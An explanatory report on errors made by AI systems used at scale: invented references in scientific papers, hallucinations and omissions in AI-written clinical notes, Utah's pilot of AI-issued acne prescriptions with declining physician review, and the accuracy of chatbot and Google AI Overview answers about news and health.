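Rates of invented references were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and higher for small teams than large ones. Most affected papers had only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Last-named authors on affected papers, who are often the senior researchers, had published 27% to 73% fewer papers before 2023 than their counterparts on comparable papers, depending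 on the archive. By 2025 they were publishing about as much as the others. Real researchers named in invented references tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

Moderators and journals removed few of these references. Papers that arXiv rejected had 4.5 times the hallucination rate of those it accepted, although its moderators do not systematically check reference lists. Accepted papers still contained an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references in submissions. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. That figure may overstate the journals' failure if some of those references were real works missing from the databases, which an editor had no reason to remove.

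### The Lancet audit

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) checked references in 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. They checked only the 97.1 million references (77% of the total) that had a PubMed ID, which identifies an entry in the main index of biomedical research.

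Software compared the title in each reference with the title registered under its ID. Automated filters and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, then discarded mismatches caused by formatting faults or loosely abbreviated titles. The software searched for the remaining mismatched titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted titles found in none of them as fabricated and the rest as reference errors.

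The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The letter's "fabrication rate" rose from about 4 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers. This rate must count references rather than papers, because one in 277 is only 36 papers per 10,000. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers therefore rose more than twelvefold, while the share of papers affected rose about tenfold.

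Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. They had acted on only about 45. Many of the others were just months old, so the figure may partly reflect problems no one had noticed yet. Some also needed no correction, since three reviewers who checked a sample of 500 entries found that about 9% of the references the system called fabricated were not.

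### Why the two rates differ

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | All that appeared to be academic | Only those with a PubMed ID |
| What counts | Unmatched titles above the level before ChatGPT | Individual titles found in none of four databases |
| Treatment of ordinary errors | Subtracted as a group | Filtered out one by one |
| Rate in PubMed Central, late 2025 | 0.27% of references (August) | About 0.013% of references checked (last quarter) |

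The 0.013% is calculated from the Lancet audit's 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers and its average of 39 checked references per paper.

The PubMed ID requirement probably explains much of the gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no ID, so the Lancet audit checked an invented reference only if it carried another paper's ID. If the audit caught every invented reference among those it checked, a little over 1% of the references it skipped would have to be invented to match Zhao and colleagues' rate. That is plausible, but the audit also missed an unknown number of invented references among those it checked. The number is unknown because the validation covered only entries the system had flagged.

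Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if ordinary errors have become more common since 2022. Authors in 2025 cite many works from 2024 and 2025, which databases may not have indexed yet, and a fixed baseline would count any missing works as hallucinations. The Google Scholar search should find many of these works. The two rates are therefore best read as a low count of one detectable kind of fake and a broader estimate that depends on the baseline.

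### Is AI the cause?

Neither audit included observations of anyone using a chatbot. The Lancet team could not determine the cause. They named paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers) and changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes as possible contributors, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Topaz told 林 about a suspicious group of 11 papers that one journal published within a year. The same two authors' names recurred, and the papers contained 15 fabricated references across unrelated fields.

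Invented references existed before chatbots. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one to papers dated 2019 and 2021. A false reference still doesn't prove that AI was involved. Critics alleged that a book by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, contained hallucinated references. She disputed this, and Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

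The evidence for AI as the main cause of the overall rise is much stronger. The share of unmatched references was stable in all four of Zhao and colleagues' archives until late 2022, then rose in all four. A change in PubMed Central's indexing could not have caused the rise on arXiv or SSRN. Within arXiv, papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references, and so did subfields with more such papers (a correlation of 0.44). Some of that correlation may arise because computer scientists use AI heavily and cite very new work. Paper mills can use language models too, so they are not really a competing explanation.

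When asked for references, models invent some of them. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed a reference from each of 69 published passages and asked models without web search to supply it. The share of invented references ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half the requests, to 98.4% for Ministral 3B. Across the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%. Even when a reference had a real title and a working identifier, the author list was correct only 52% of the time. In most of the incorrect lists, the model had named the right first author and made up the others.

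Newer models do much better on easier requests. A 2023 study asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation. These requests are easier because a literature review lets the model choose well-known papers, whereas each of the 69 passages called for a reference on a narrow point.

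These improvements may not have affected published papers by the time the audits ended. Biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so those published in early 2026 were mostly written with 2025 models. Neither audit can show whether the rate has fallen since.

### How invented references got into PNAS

In September 2025, PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a commentary on immune tissue in the aging brain, which it retracted on July 6, 2026. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) recounts the case from the retraction notice. The commentary's authors used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs into formatted references and didn't check the result before submitting it. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The journal also objected to an AI-generated figure, which broke its rules on images.

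Ordinary reference software reliably converts an ID into a reference by looking up the record. A language model that does not look it up has to generate a likely title and author list. The paper's authors may have read good sources and introduced the error when formatting the references, in which case advice to "read what you cite" would not have prevented it. Checking the finished list against PubMed would have exposed the error in minutes, but nobody did so before publication, and the references went uncorrected for nine months.

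A similar experience led Topaz to start the Lancet audit. He used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that such tools hallucinate, checked the references through several rounds of revision. He still missed a false reference that the tool had added, but the journal's editor questioned it before publication.

### Wide reach, but different inventions

Language models are used widely enough in science to meet the wide-reach condition. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

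There is less evidence that different models invent the same references. Fifty of the 69 passages contained a fabricated reference when published, but the models almost never reproduced it. The titles they generated had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fakes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers matched 0.1% of the time. The models do seem to share a preference for famous authors. Zhao and colleagues found this preference even among the real references in affected papers, where checking that each reference exists would not reveal it.

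Journals' checks miss most invented references. In the biomedical papers, Zhao and colleagues found the lowest rates of invented references in the most influential tenth of journals and the highest in the least influential tenth, with no clear pattern in between. Specialists in the technology miss them too. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025.

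But the audits cover only the errors left in papers. Recent models invented about a third of the references in the 26-model test, while fewer than 1% of references appear to be invented in three of the four archives Zhao and colleagues studied. Either authors remove most of the fake references or they seldom ask a model to cite from memory. Both possibilities support the view that many errors stay local.

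### Do later papers repeat them?

An invented reference can spread when other people copy it. Google Scholar makes this easier by creating entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. A researcher who searches for the invented title then finds an entry that seems to confirm the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication but are already cited in other papers.

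This shows that fake references are reaching the tools people use to check references. It doesn't show how often authors copy a fake from one paper into another, since the same fake could have entered two papers separately. The audit would also have missed any fake that had spread widely enough, because its last step accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) treats copying as an open question and suggests tracing it through the odd combinations of title, authors and identifier that fakes contain.

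Review articles are a particular concern because doctors and guideline writers rely on them. The Lancet audit found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 reviews and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. But reviews have longer reference lists, so a reference in a review may be no more likely to be fake than one in another paper. Topaz warns that such errors could pass from reviews into clinical guidelines, but neither audit traced an invented reference to a changed guideline or a harmed patient. The harm also depends on what the reference supports. Deleting one that supports a well-known fact in an introduction changes nothing. But in one surgical paper, 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated, which leaves little reason to trust the rest.

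Zhao and colleagues also fear that future models will learn today's fake references, because developers train models on the same open-access papers. The 0.1% overlap in identifiers suggests that this had barely happened in the models tested, at least when they answered from memory. A model that searches the web could still find a fake reference in a published paper and repeat it.

In a related failure, AI research tools have cited retracted papers. In a 2025 test described by beSpacific, *MIT Technology Review* asked four tools questions based on 21 retracted papers from an earlier study. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions. After Consensus added better retraction data, it cited only five. So a retraction does not by itself stop an error from circulating, but a company can fix much of the problem for all its users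 at once.

### Retract or correct?

Journals disagree about what an invented reference implies about the rest of the paper. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes the dispute. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue for retracting any paper that contains an invented reference, because authors are responsible for the whole text. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, would base the decision on how much the results depend on the citation. Topaz also favors correction for papers with one or two incidental fakes, and 91% of the affected papers had no more than two.

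Automatic retraction would give authors a stronger reason to check their references, but it would also remove sound findings over a formatting mistake like the one in PNAS. Correction seems the better default when the sources are real and the authors can produce them. Either way, someone has to find the error first, and checking 2.5 million papers requires software.

### How well automated checks work

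İlter's own research shows how badly such software can fail. In January 2026 he reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. In November he withdrew the figure. None of the 939 citations his software had flagged was fabricated. The software had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces joined identifiers to the words after them, so valid links appeared broken. It had also mistaken fragments of tables for references and extracted nothing from 16 of the papers.

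He then read the references from the papers' source files and reviewed the doubtful ones by hand, with help from Claude. This time he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Eleven were in two papers, so the rate could easily differ in another set of 50 papers.

Nine of the 13 fabricated references combined parts of real works. One cited the well-known paper "Self-Refine" with its correct arXiv number but invented authors and extra words in the title, so checking the number alone would not have exposed it. İlter's improved software initially classed only five of the 13 as likely fabrications, along with 44 references that were not fabricated. The other eight looked like slightly misquoted versions of real papers.

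Specialized tools may do better. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports an accuracy of 97.2% for CiteAudit, an open tool that checks references against databases and web searches. GPT-5.2 caught many fakes but also flagged nearly half of the genuine references. In a list of 50 genuine references, it would raise close to 25 false alarms, while CiteAudit would raise one or two if it is equally accurate on real and fake references. At the rate of fake references Zhao and colleagues report for PubMed Central, more than nine in ten of CiteAudit's flags would still be false alarms. Rejecting papers automatically because of a flag would therefore be a mistake, but an editor can look up one or two references per paper.

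Publishers have begun to use such checks. According to 李 and 梅, a spokesperson for the *Science* journals said that the journals already screened references with automated tools and had found no fabricated ones in their published papers. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts to their authors when references look suspect, and usually rejects a manuscript if more than a small proportion of its references are suspect. PLOS was still exploring its options.

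It may be simpler to stop models from writing references at all. In the experiments for *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models had to choose citations from a list of real records. On average, no more than 1.4% of any model's citations matched nothing on the list, although the weakest model reached 2.4% in some rounds. Software can delete the unmatched citations and fill in the authors, title and journal for the rest from the records. An author would then have to check only whether each cited paper supports the sentence citing it, which none of these tools or audits measured.

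## Medicine: AI-written notes and prescriptions

The note a doctor signs is often the only lasting record of what a patient said, so it is harder to check than a suspicious reference, which an editor can look up in a database. Many clinicians now draft that note with an "ambient scribe", software that records and transcribes a consultation, then uses a language model to write it up. Invented or missing sentences can mislead the next doctor who reads the note, but a hallucination rate doesn't count the missing ones.

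### Inventions and omissions

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 AI-written notes. The notes came from 18 experiments, each running 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations through a particular prompt or workflow. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

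A sentence in the note was a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. A sentence in the transcript was an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. The doctors called either kind of error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
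|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major, share of errors | 44% | 17% |
| Errors per 100 notes | 42 | 380 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Hallucinations were more than twice as likely as omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of all major errors. A hospital that compared AI scribes only by hallucination rate would ignore about three-quarters of the errors that could change a patient's care.

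The 1.47% hallucination rate is an average over good and bad prompts, not the rate of any one system. One workflow, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total, while a simpler prompt produced nine. The best prompt that Asgari and colleagues describe in detail cut major hallucinations to one across 25 notes but still left ten major omissions.

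Some omissions occur because the information is never spoken, so a better language model could not recover it from an audio recording. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on 100 simulated medication histories, in which some details were visible but not spoken. With video, the scribe recorded 98% of 2,160 details correctly and omitted 10. With sound alone, it omitted 358, and its accuracy on the strength and form of medicines fell from 97% to 28%.

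### Why one audit finds 1.47% and another finds one note in three

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, which included recorded mock consultations and scenarios the researchers wrote. Claude Opus 5 searched the resulting 565 notes and listed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to keep. Claude and GPT-5.5 then checked each of those against the transcript, under instructions to reject any they could reasonably refute, and a third model broke ties.

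This left 618 findings, many of them repeats of the same error, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. The scribes had no access to patient records, so some invented a patient's identity or a date that a hospital's system would normally supply. Without those errors, the figure is 24.8%.

Two of the three products reported physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still contained a physical examination section that described the rash. A doctor who read the note later would have no reason to doubt that section, because notes ordinarily include one.

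Most of the gap between one note in three and 1.47% arises because the first figure counts notes and the second counts sentences. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 29 sentences, so 191 hallucinated sentences could have affected up to 42% of the notes. Fox and colleagues found a failure in 43% of notes on the collection of mock consultations that both studies used. The match is partly a coincidence, because that count includes omissions and leaves out errors the software classified as unimportant.

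The reviewer's instructions also have a large effect on the measured failure rate. Fox and colleagues repeated the review on a fifth of the notes with a more lenient standard for accepting an error. The share of proposed errors accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes found to contain a failure rose from 28% to 97%. The headline figure comes from the strict standard and may be too low. A physician on the team examined nine errors that the software had rated important and then rejected, and judged all nine to be genuine.

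Differences of this kind help explain why published hallucination rates for medical summaries run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting such studies. They also affect how important omissions appear. Fox and colleagues cite earlier audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, compared with 23% in their own. The share of notes with omissions differed less. It was 15% in their audit, and physicians who reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes in an earlier pilot reported omissions in 18%.

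### Counting dangerous errors separately

A single error rate can make the more dangerous of two AI scribes look safer. Suppose one scribe makes 40 errors in 100 notes. One is dangerous, and nearly all the others are slips such as the wrong name for a patient's employer. Another scribe makes only eight errors in 100 notes, a fifth as many, but four of them are wrong doses or missing allergies, so it makes four times as many dangerous errors as the first.

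Few studies make this distinction. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients. Severity is harder to judge than the existence of an error. When a physician in Fox and colleagues' study graded 20 missing facts using written criteria, the grades matched the existing ones 70% of the time and were one level off in the rest. A "major" rating is also a prediction of possible harm, since both studies used consultations with no real patients.

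### Compared with notes written by clinicians

Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians' own notes average at least one error and four omissions each. The AI-written notes in their study averaged 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions. Only the omission figures are roughly comparable, because "error" may cover more than hallucination.

Direct comparisons of AI-written and clinician-written notes give mixed results. In 2024, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* found that reviewers scored AI-written notes below physicians' notes on correctness (4.52 against 4.90 out of 5) and patient safety (4.06 against 4.50). A later outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared only 18 pairs of notes and found the AI notes slightly less accurate than clinicians' notes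 (4.67 against 4.83) but more thorough (4.56 against 3.94).

Fox and colleagues describe two larger comparisons in which people did better than AI scribes. In one, 30 raters who did not know who had written each note scored the notes of 11 scribe products below those of human note-takers on every measure. In the other, by a scribe company's own researchers, 31% of the AI notes contained a hallucination, compared with 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been true observations that a transcript can't confirm because nobody said them aloud, such as a patient's limp. A scribe that only hears the consultation can't make such observations.

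The evidence suggests that AI notes contain somewhat more false statements than clinicians' notes. It is less clear which notes omit more information. A hospital's decision about whether to use AI notes also depends on how doctors review the drafts, because the reviewed version goes into the patient's record.

### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Suppliers' main reassurance is that a clinician reads and signs every note. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians who audited a random selection of their own AI notes found hallucinations and omissions infrequent, and considered the scribe safe as long as somebody examined each note before submitting it. But such an audit can't count errors that the same clinician misses both when first reviewing the note and when auditing it.

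Clinicians notice some serious errors. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyzed comments that clinicians sent through Abridge's AI scribe. The comments included 72 reports of medication errors, including wrong doses and fabricated details. These reports can't be used to estimate the share of errors that clinicians catch, because clinicians don't report errors they miss.

Fox and colleagues cite an AI scribe company's study of 385 consultations, in which automated review found errors in 24.4% of AI notes and clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. If every automated finding was real, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes. The true share is probably lower, because the company deliberately made the automated review more sensitive and some of its findings may have been trivial or wrong.

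Doctors can check an AI-written note against their own memory of the consultation, an advantage that the lawyers who signed unchecked briefs did not have. This helps most when the note contains a false statement that contradicts a fresh memory. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the note reminds the doctor of what is missing. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) warns that reviewers who trust automated drafts may overlook omissions more often than visible errors, though it doesn't test this.

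*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' audit, found that judge models detected omissions at a rate close to chance. The paper explains that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to check. A hospital that used a judge model to screen its notes could therefore catch many inventions and still miss omissions, which are the more common kind of major error.

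More accurate scribes may also lead doctors to review notes less carefully. Suppose a scribe makes ten serious errors per 100 notes and the doctor catches nine. If an improved version makes only two, but the doctor has come to trust it and catches just one, one serious error per 100 notes still reaches the patient record. A hospital could test for this by inserting known errors into draft notes, measuring how many clinicians catch in their usual review, and removing the rest before the notes enter the record.

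Careful review also takes up some of the time that AI scribes are supposed to save. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of 710 emergency visits in which physicians typed more into AI-drafted notes than into notes drafted by human scribes. The AI-drafted notes were similar in quality for adults but worse for children.

### Utah lets software prescribe

An AI scribe's draft enters the record only after a clinician signs it. A Utah pilot that began on October 5, 2026 gradually removes the clinician's sign-off for prescriptions. In the pilot, an app from the startup Nolla Health assesses adults with mild to moderate acne and issues their first prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports a starting price of $4.99 a month.

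Patients answer questions and scan their faces from five angles. The software chooses from a short list of creams and gels that includes tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software can't order oral medicines, and fixed rules block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

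The list prevents the system from inventing a drug, as a chatbot might invent a court case, but the system can still make a wrong choice. It could mistake another skin condition for acne or miss that a case is severe, just as the models in Demir's legal test picked the wrong holding from a fixed list. The pregnancy rule also works only if the patient knows she is pregnant and reports it.

Physicians review less as the pilot grows:

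| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every prescription afterward, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every side effect or referral |

The state's account of this schedule matches the company's, which is quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

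### How much 100 clean cases can prove

If a system makes a dangerous error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is therefore the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, when no dangerous errors are seen.

| Cases reviewed with no errors | Upper limit on the true rate | Chance of seeing no errors if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
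|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Even if the first stage were error-free, the true rate of dangerous errors could therefore be as high as one patient in 34. Five hundred error-free cases would lower that limit to about one in 170. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 error-free reviews, and Nolla would have to issue 30,000 prescriptions to produce that many if 10% of them were reviewed.

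These limits are correct only if the physicians catch every error. If they catch 80%, the limit after 100 clean cases rises from 3% to 3.7%. The limits also apply to later patients only if those patients resemble the early ones, and the first people to sign up may be younger or healthier.

Requiring 95% agreement is less strict than requiring no errors. If physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. Some disagreements may be harmless, since two dermatologists may reasonably prefer different creams. Nolla reports more than 96% agreement from earlier use, and its medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested over 10,000 cases beforehand. That many cases could establish a very low rate of dangerous errors, but only if the company counted those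 errors separately and published the result.

A sample is good for finding frequent errors but often misses rare ones. If the software issued 5,000 prescriptions in a month and made five dangerous errors, a 10% sample would miss all five 59% of the time. The additional review of every side effect should find some of the errors the sample misses, but only after the patient has used the medicine.

Utah has already changed a different pilot in a way that fits this arithmetic. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it needs 250 within each group of medicines. Under the old rule, a group with only 20 prescriptions could have moved to lighter review once the total reached 250, even though 20 prescriptions without an error are compatible with an error rate of 14%.

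About three months into that pilot, a clinician was still authorizing every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious incidents and said it was too early for firm conclusions. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, Utah officials wrote that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That comparison is a better standard than a fixed 95%, because it allows for ordinary differences in judgment.

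This much uncertainty is reasonable for mild acne, because a wrong cream seldom does lasting harm and the patient can stop using it. The same 500 clean cases would be far too few for a blood thinner. Utah's office likewise says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

### The five conditions in medicine

Scribes are already widely used. One randomized trial that Fox and colleagues cite covered more than 48,000 visits with two products. Abridge's scribe appears in both the feedback study and the comparison of 710 emergency visits, so doctors in different settings depend on the same supplier. Nolla's app, by contrast, covers only one condition in one state.

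When many hospitals share a supplier, each may see too few errors to recognize a fault in the software. For example, if 100 hospitals each produce 10,000 notes a month with the same AI scribe, and an update adds one dangerous error per 1,000 notes, each hospital gets ten new errors a month. If doctors notice and report a tenth of them, each hospital receives one complaint a month, which looks like an isolated mistake. The supplier receives all 100 complaints and could see the pattern, so hospitals rely heavily on it to look for one and tell them.

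Changing suppliers may not remove a fault, because different scribes can make the same types of error. Invented examinations appeared in notes from two of the three products, and *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in all six scribes it tested. But because patients differ, two hospitals will rarely have the same false sentence in their records.

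Checking is stronger in medicine than in the court cases where nobody read the citations, but it depends mostly on one person, who may have little time and can't easily see what is missing. Pharmacists and later doctors can also check for a dangerous dose, but they have no independent way to check whether an examination took place or whether the note left out a symptom.

Errors in a note could spread easily, because another doctor may rely on it when deciding on treatment, and software that summarizes the patient's record would repeat a false finding. But neither Asgari and colleagues nor Fox and colleagues could follow an error into later care, since their consultations involved no real patients. The evidence that errors spread is therefore weaker in medicine than in science.

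Withdrawing AI after a failure works very differently for prescriptions and notes. In Utah, a severe adverse event or critical failure triggers a report to the state within 24 hours and returns every prescription to physician review. A hospital that found a fault in its AI scribe would first have to work out which notes the faulty version had written, and none of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested gave the researchers a version number.

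## Search engines and chatbots as a source of facts and news

When someone asks a chatbot or a search engine a question, the answer goes straight to them, without the check that a doctor is supposed to make before an AI-written note enters the record or a lawyer before filing a brief. Because the same few systems also answer everyone else, chatbots and search engines are the clearest case of AI used as infrastructure.

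OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above ordinary search results, reach 2.5 billion users a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026).

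*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 57% of people had seen an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the past week. Thirty-eight percent had used generative AI to get information, up from 11% in 2024. Across the six countries with earlier data, 9% used it for news, triple the share two years earlier. In Britain, one in five people use AI to access news, according to a survey by the media regulator Ofcom reported in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026).

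### How journalists graded answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC, is one of the largest tests of AI answers about current events. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, came from real searches. Journalists at the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

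The table shows the share of answers with a "significant" problem. The last row, which leaves out misquotations, is calculated from the counts in the report.

| | All four | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant problem | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Factual accuracy, without quotations | 17% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |

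Including misquotations, 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem, meaning an error that could materially mislead the reader. This figure comes closest to the share of answers that were false, because the 45% also covers missing context and opinions presented as fact.

A sourcing problem means that the cited page does not support the claim, or that the answer gives no source or a wrong one. As in HalluHard, a claim with a sourcing problem may still be true, and a properly cited claim can be wrong. For example, Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was underway in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. An assistant can also rank worst on sourcing and best on accuracy, as Gemini did with by far the most sourcing problems but the fewest factual errors outside quotations. The rates for sourcing problems (31%) and factual errors (20%) add up to 51%, which is more than the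 45% total, so at least 6% of answers must have had both.

Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would add. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since in the report they ask for more control over how AI companies use their content.

The EBU calls the errors "systemic" because they appeared in every language and every assistant. That shows the errors are common, but not that assistants fail on the same questions or that errors spread from one to another. Some of the examples are better evidence of shared failure. In late May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 47% of answers to the Myanmar question, compared with 9% of answers to a question about how many countries would host the 2026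 World Cup.

On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, although the questions and some product versions had changed. The EBU does not appear to have repeated the test in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers an EBU event that July, still cites the 2025 figures. The companies have updated their models since those figures were collected.

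### Google's AI Overviews

Three tests from 2026 give very different error rates for AI Overviews, mainly because they measure different things.

| | Hard trivia (February) | Trending US searches (March and April) | Health questions (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 4,326 questions | 55,393 searches | 3,611 questions |
| Unit | Whole answers | Single claims | Statements with a citation |
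| Failure | Wrong answer | No support in the cited pages | No support in the cited pages |
| Rate | 9% | 11% | 43% |

Oumi, an AI company, ran the trivia test by typing the SimpleQA questions into Google and having AI models grade the answers. Search Engine Land reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total to about 39%. The standard for full support is strict, because an answer fails if one sentence is unsupported. Google called the test flawed and said it did not reflect what people search for, TechSpot reports.

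*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) split AI answers to searches that were popular at the time into 98,020 claims and compared them with the pages the answers cited. About 4% of the claims conflicted with those pages. Another 7% were not addressed in the text the software could retrieve, though it may have missed text that supports some of them.

Agnoli and colleagues ran the newest test, collecting answers on September 16–18, 2026. Their questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations published by OpenAI, and averaged 44 words. Google showed an AI Overview for 96% of them. The researchers used Oumi's classifier to check each cited statement against its sources. Its verdicts matched people's on 81 of 100 statements and were usually too strict when they differed. After correcting for these mistakes, the researchers estimated that the sources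 supported about 57% of cited statements. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then graded the answers against checklists written by physicians. In the researchers' check, it agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with each other. The overviews earned 38% of the available points. Answers lost points for omissions as well as errors, and the overviews scored 54% on accuracy but only 22% on completeness. Most worryingly, when a physician had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the overviews made such a claim.

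Accuracy on the checklists was unrelated to how well the sources supported the answer, so a reader who finds a statement on the linked page still can't tell whether it is good medical advice. Overviews cited no sources for 18% of the questions the researchers classed as high risk, compared with 6% of the low-risk ones.

### How many wrong answers is that?

Google will handle more than five trillion searches in 2026, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overviews show millions of wrong answers every hour*. That is about 570 million an hour. If every search produced an AI answer and 9% of the answers were wrong, Google would show about 51 million wrong answers an hour, in line with the article's "tens of millions".

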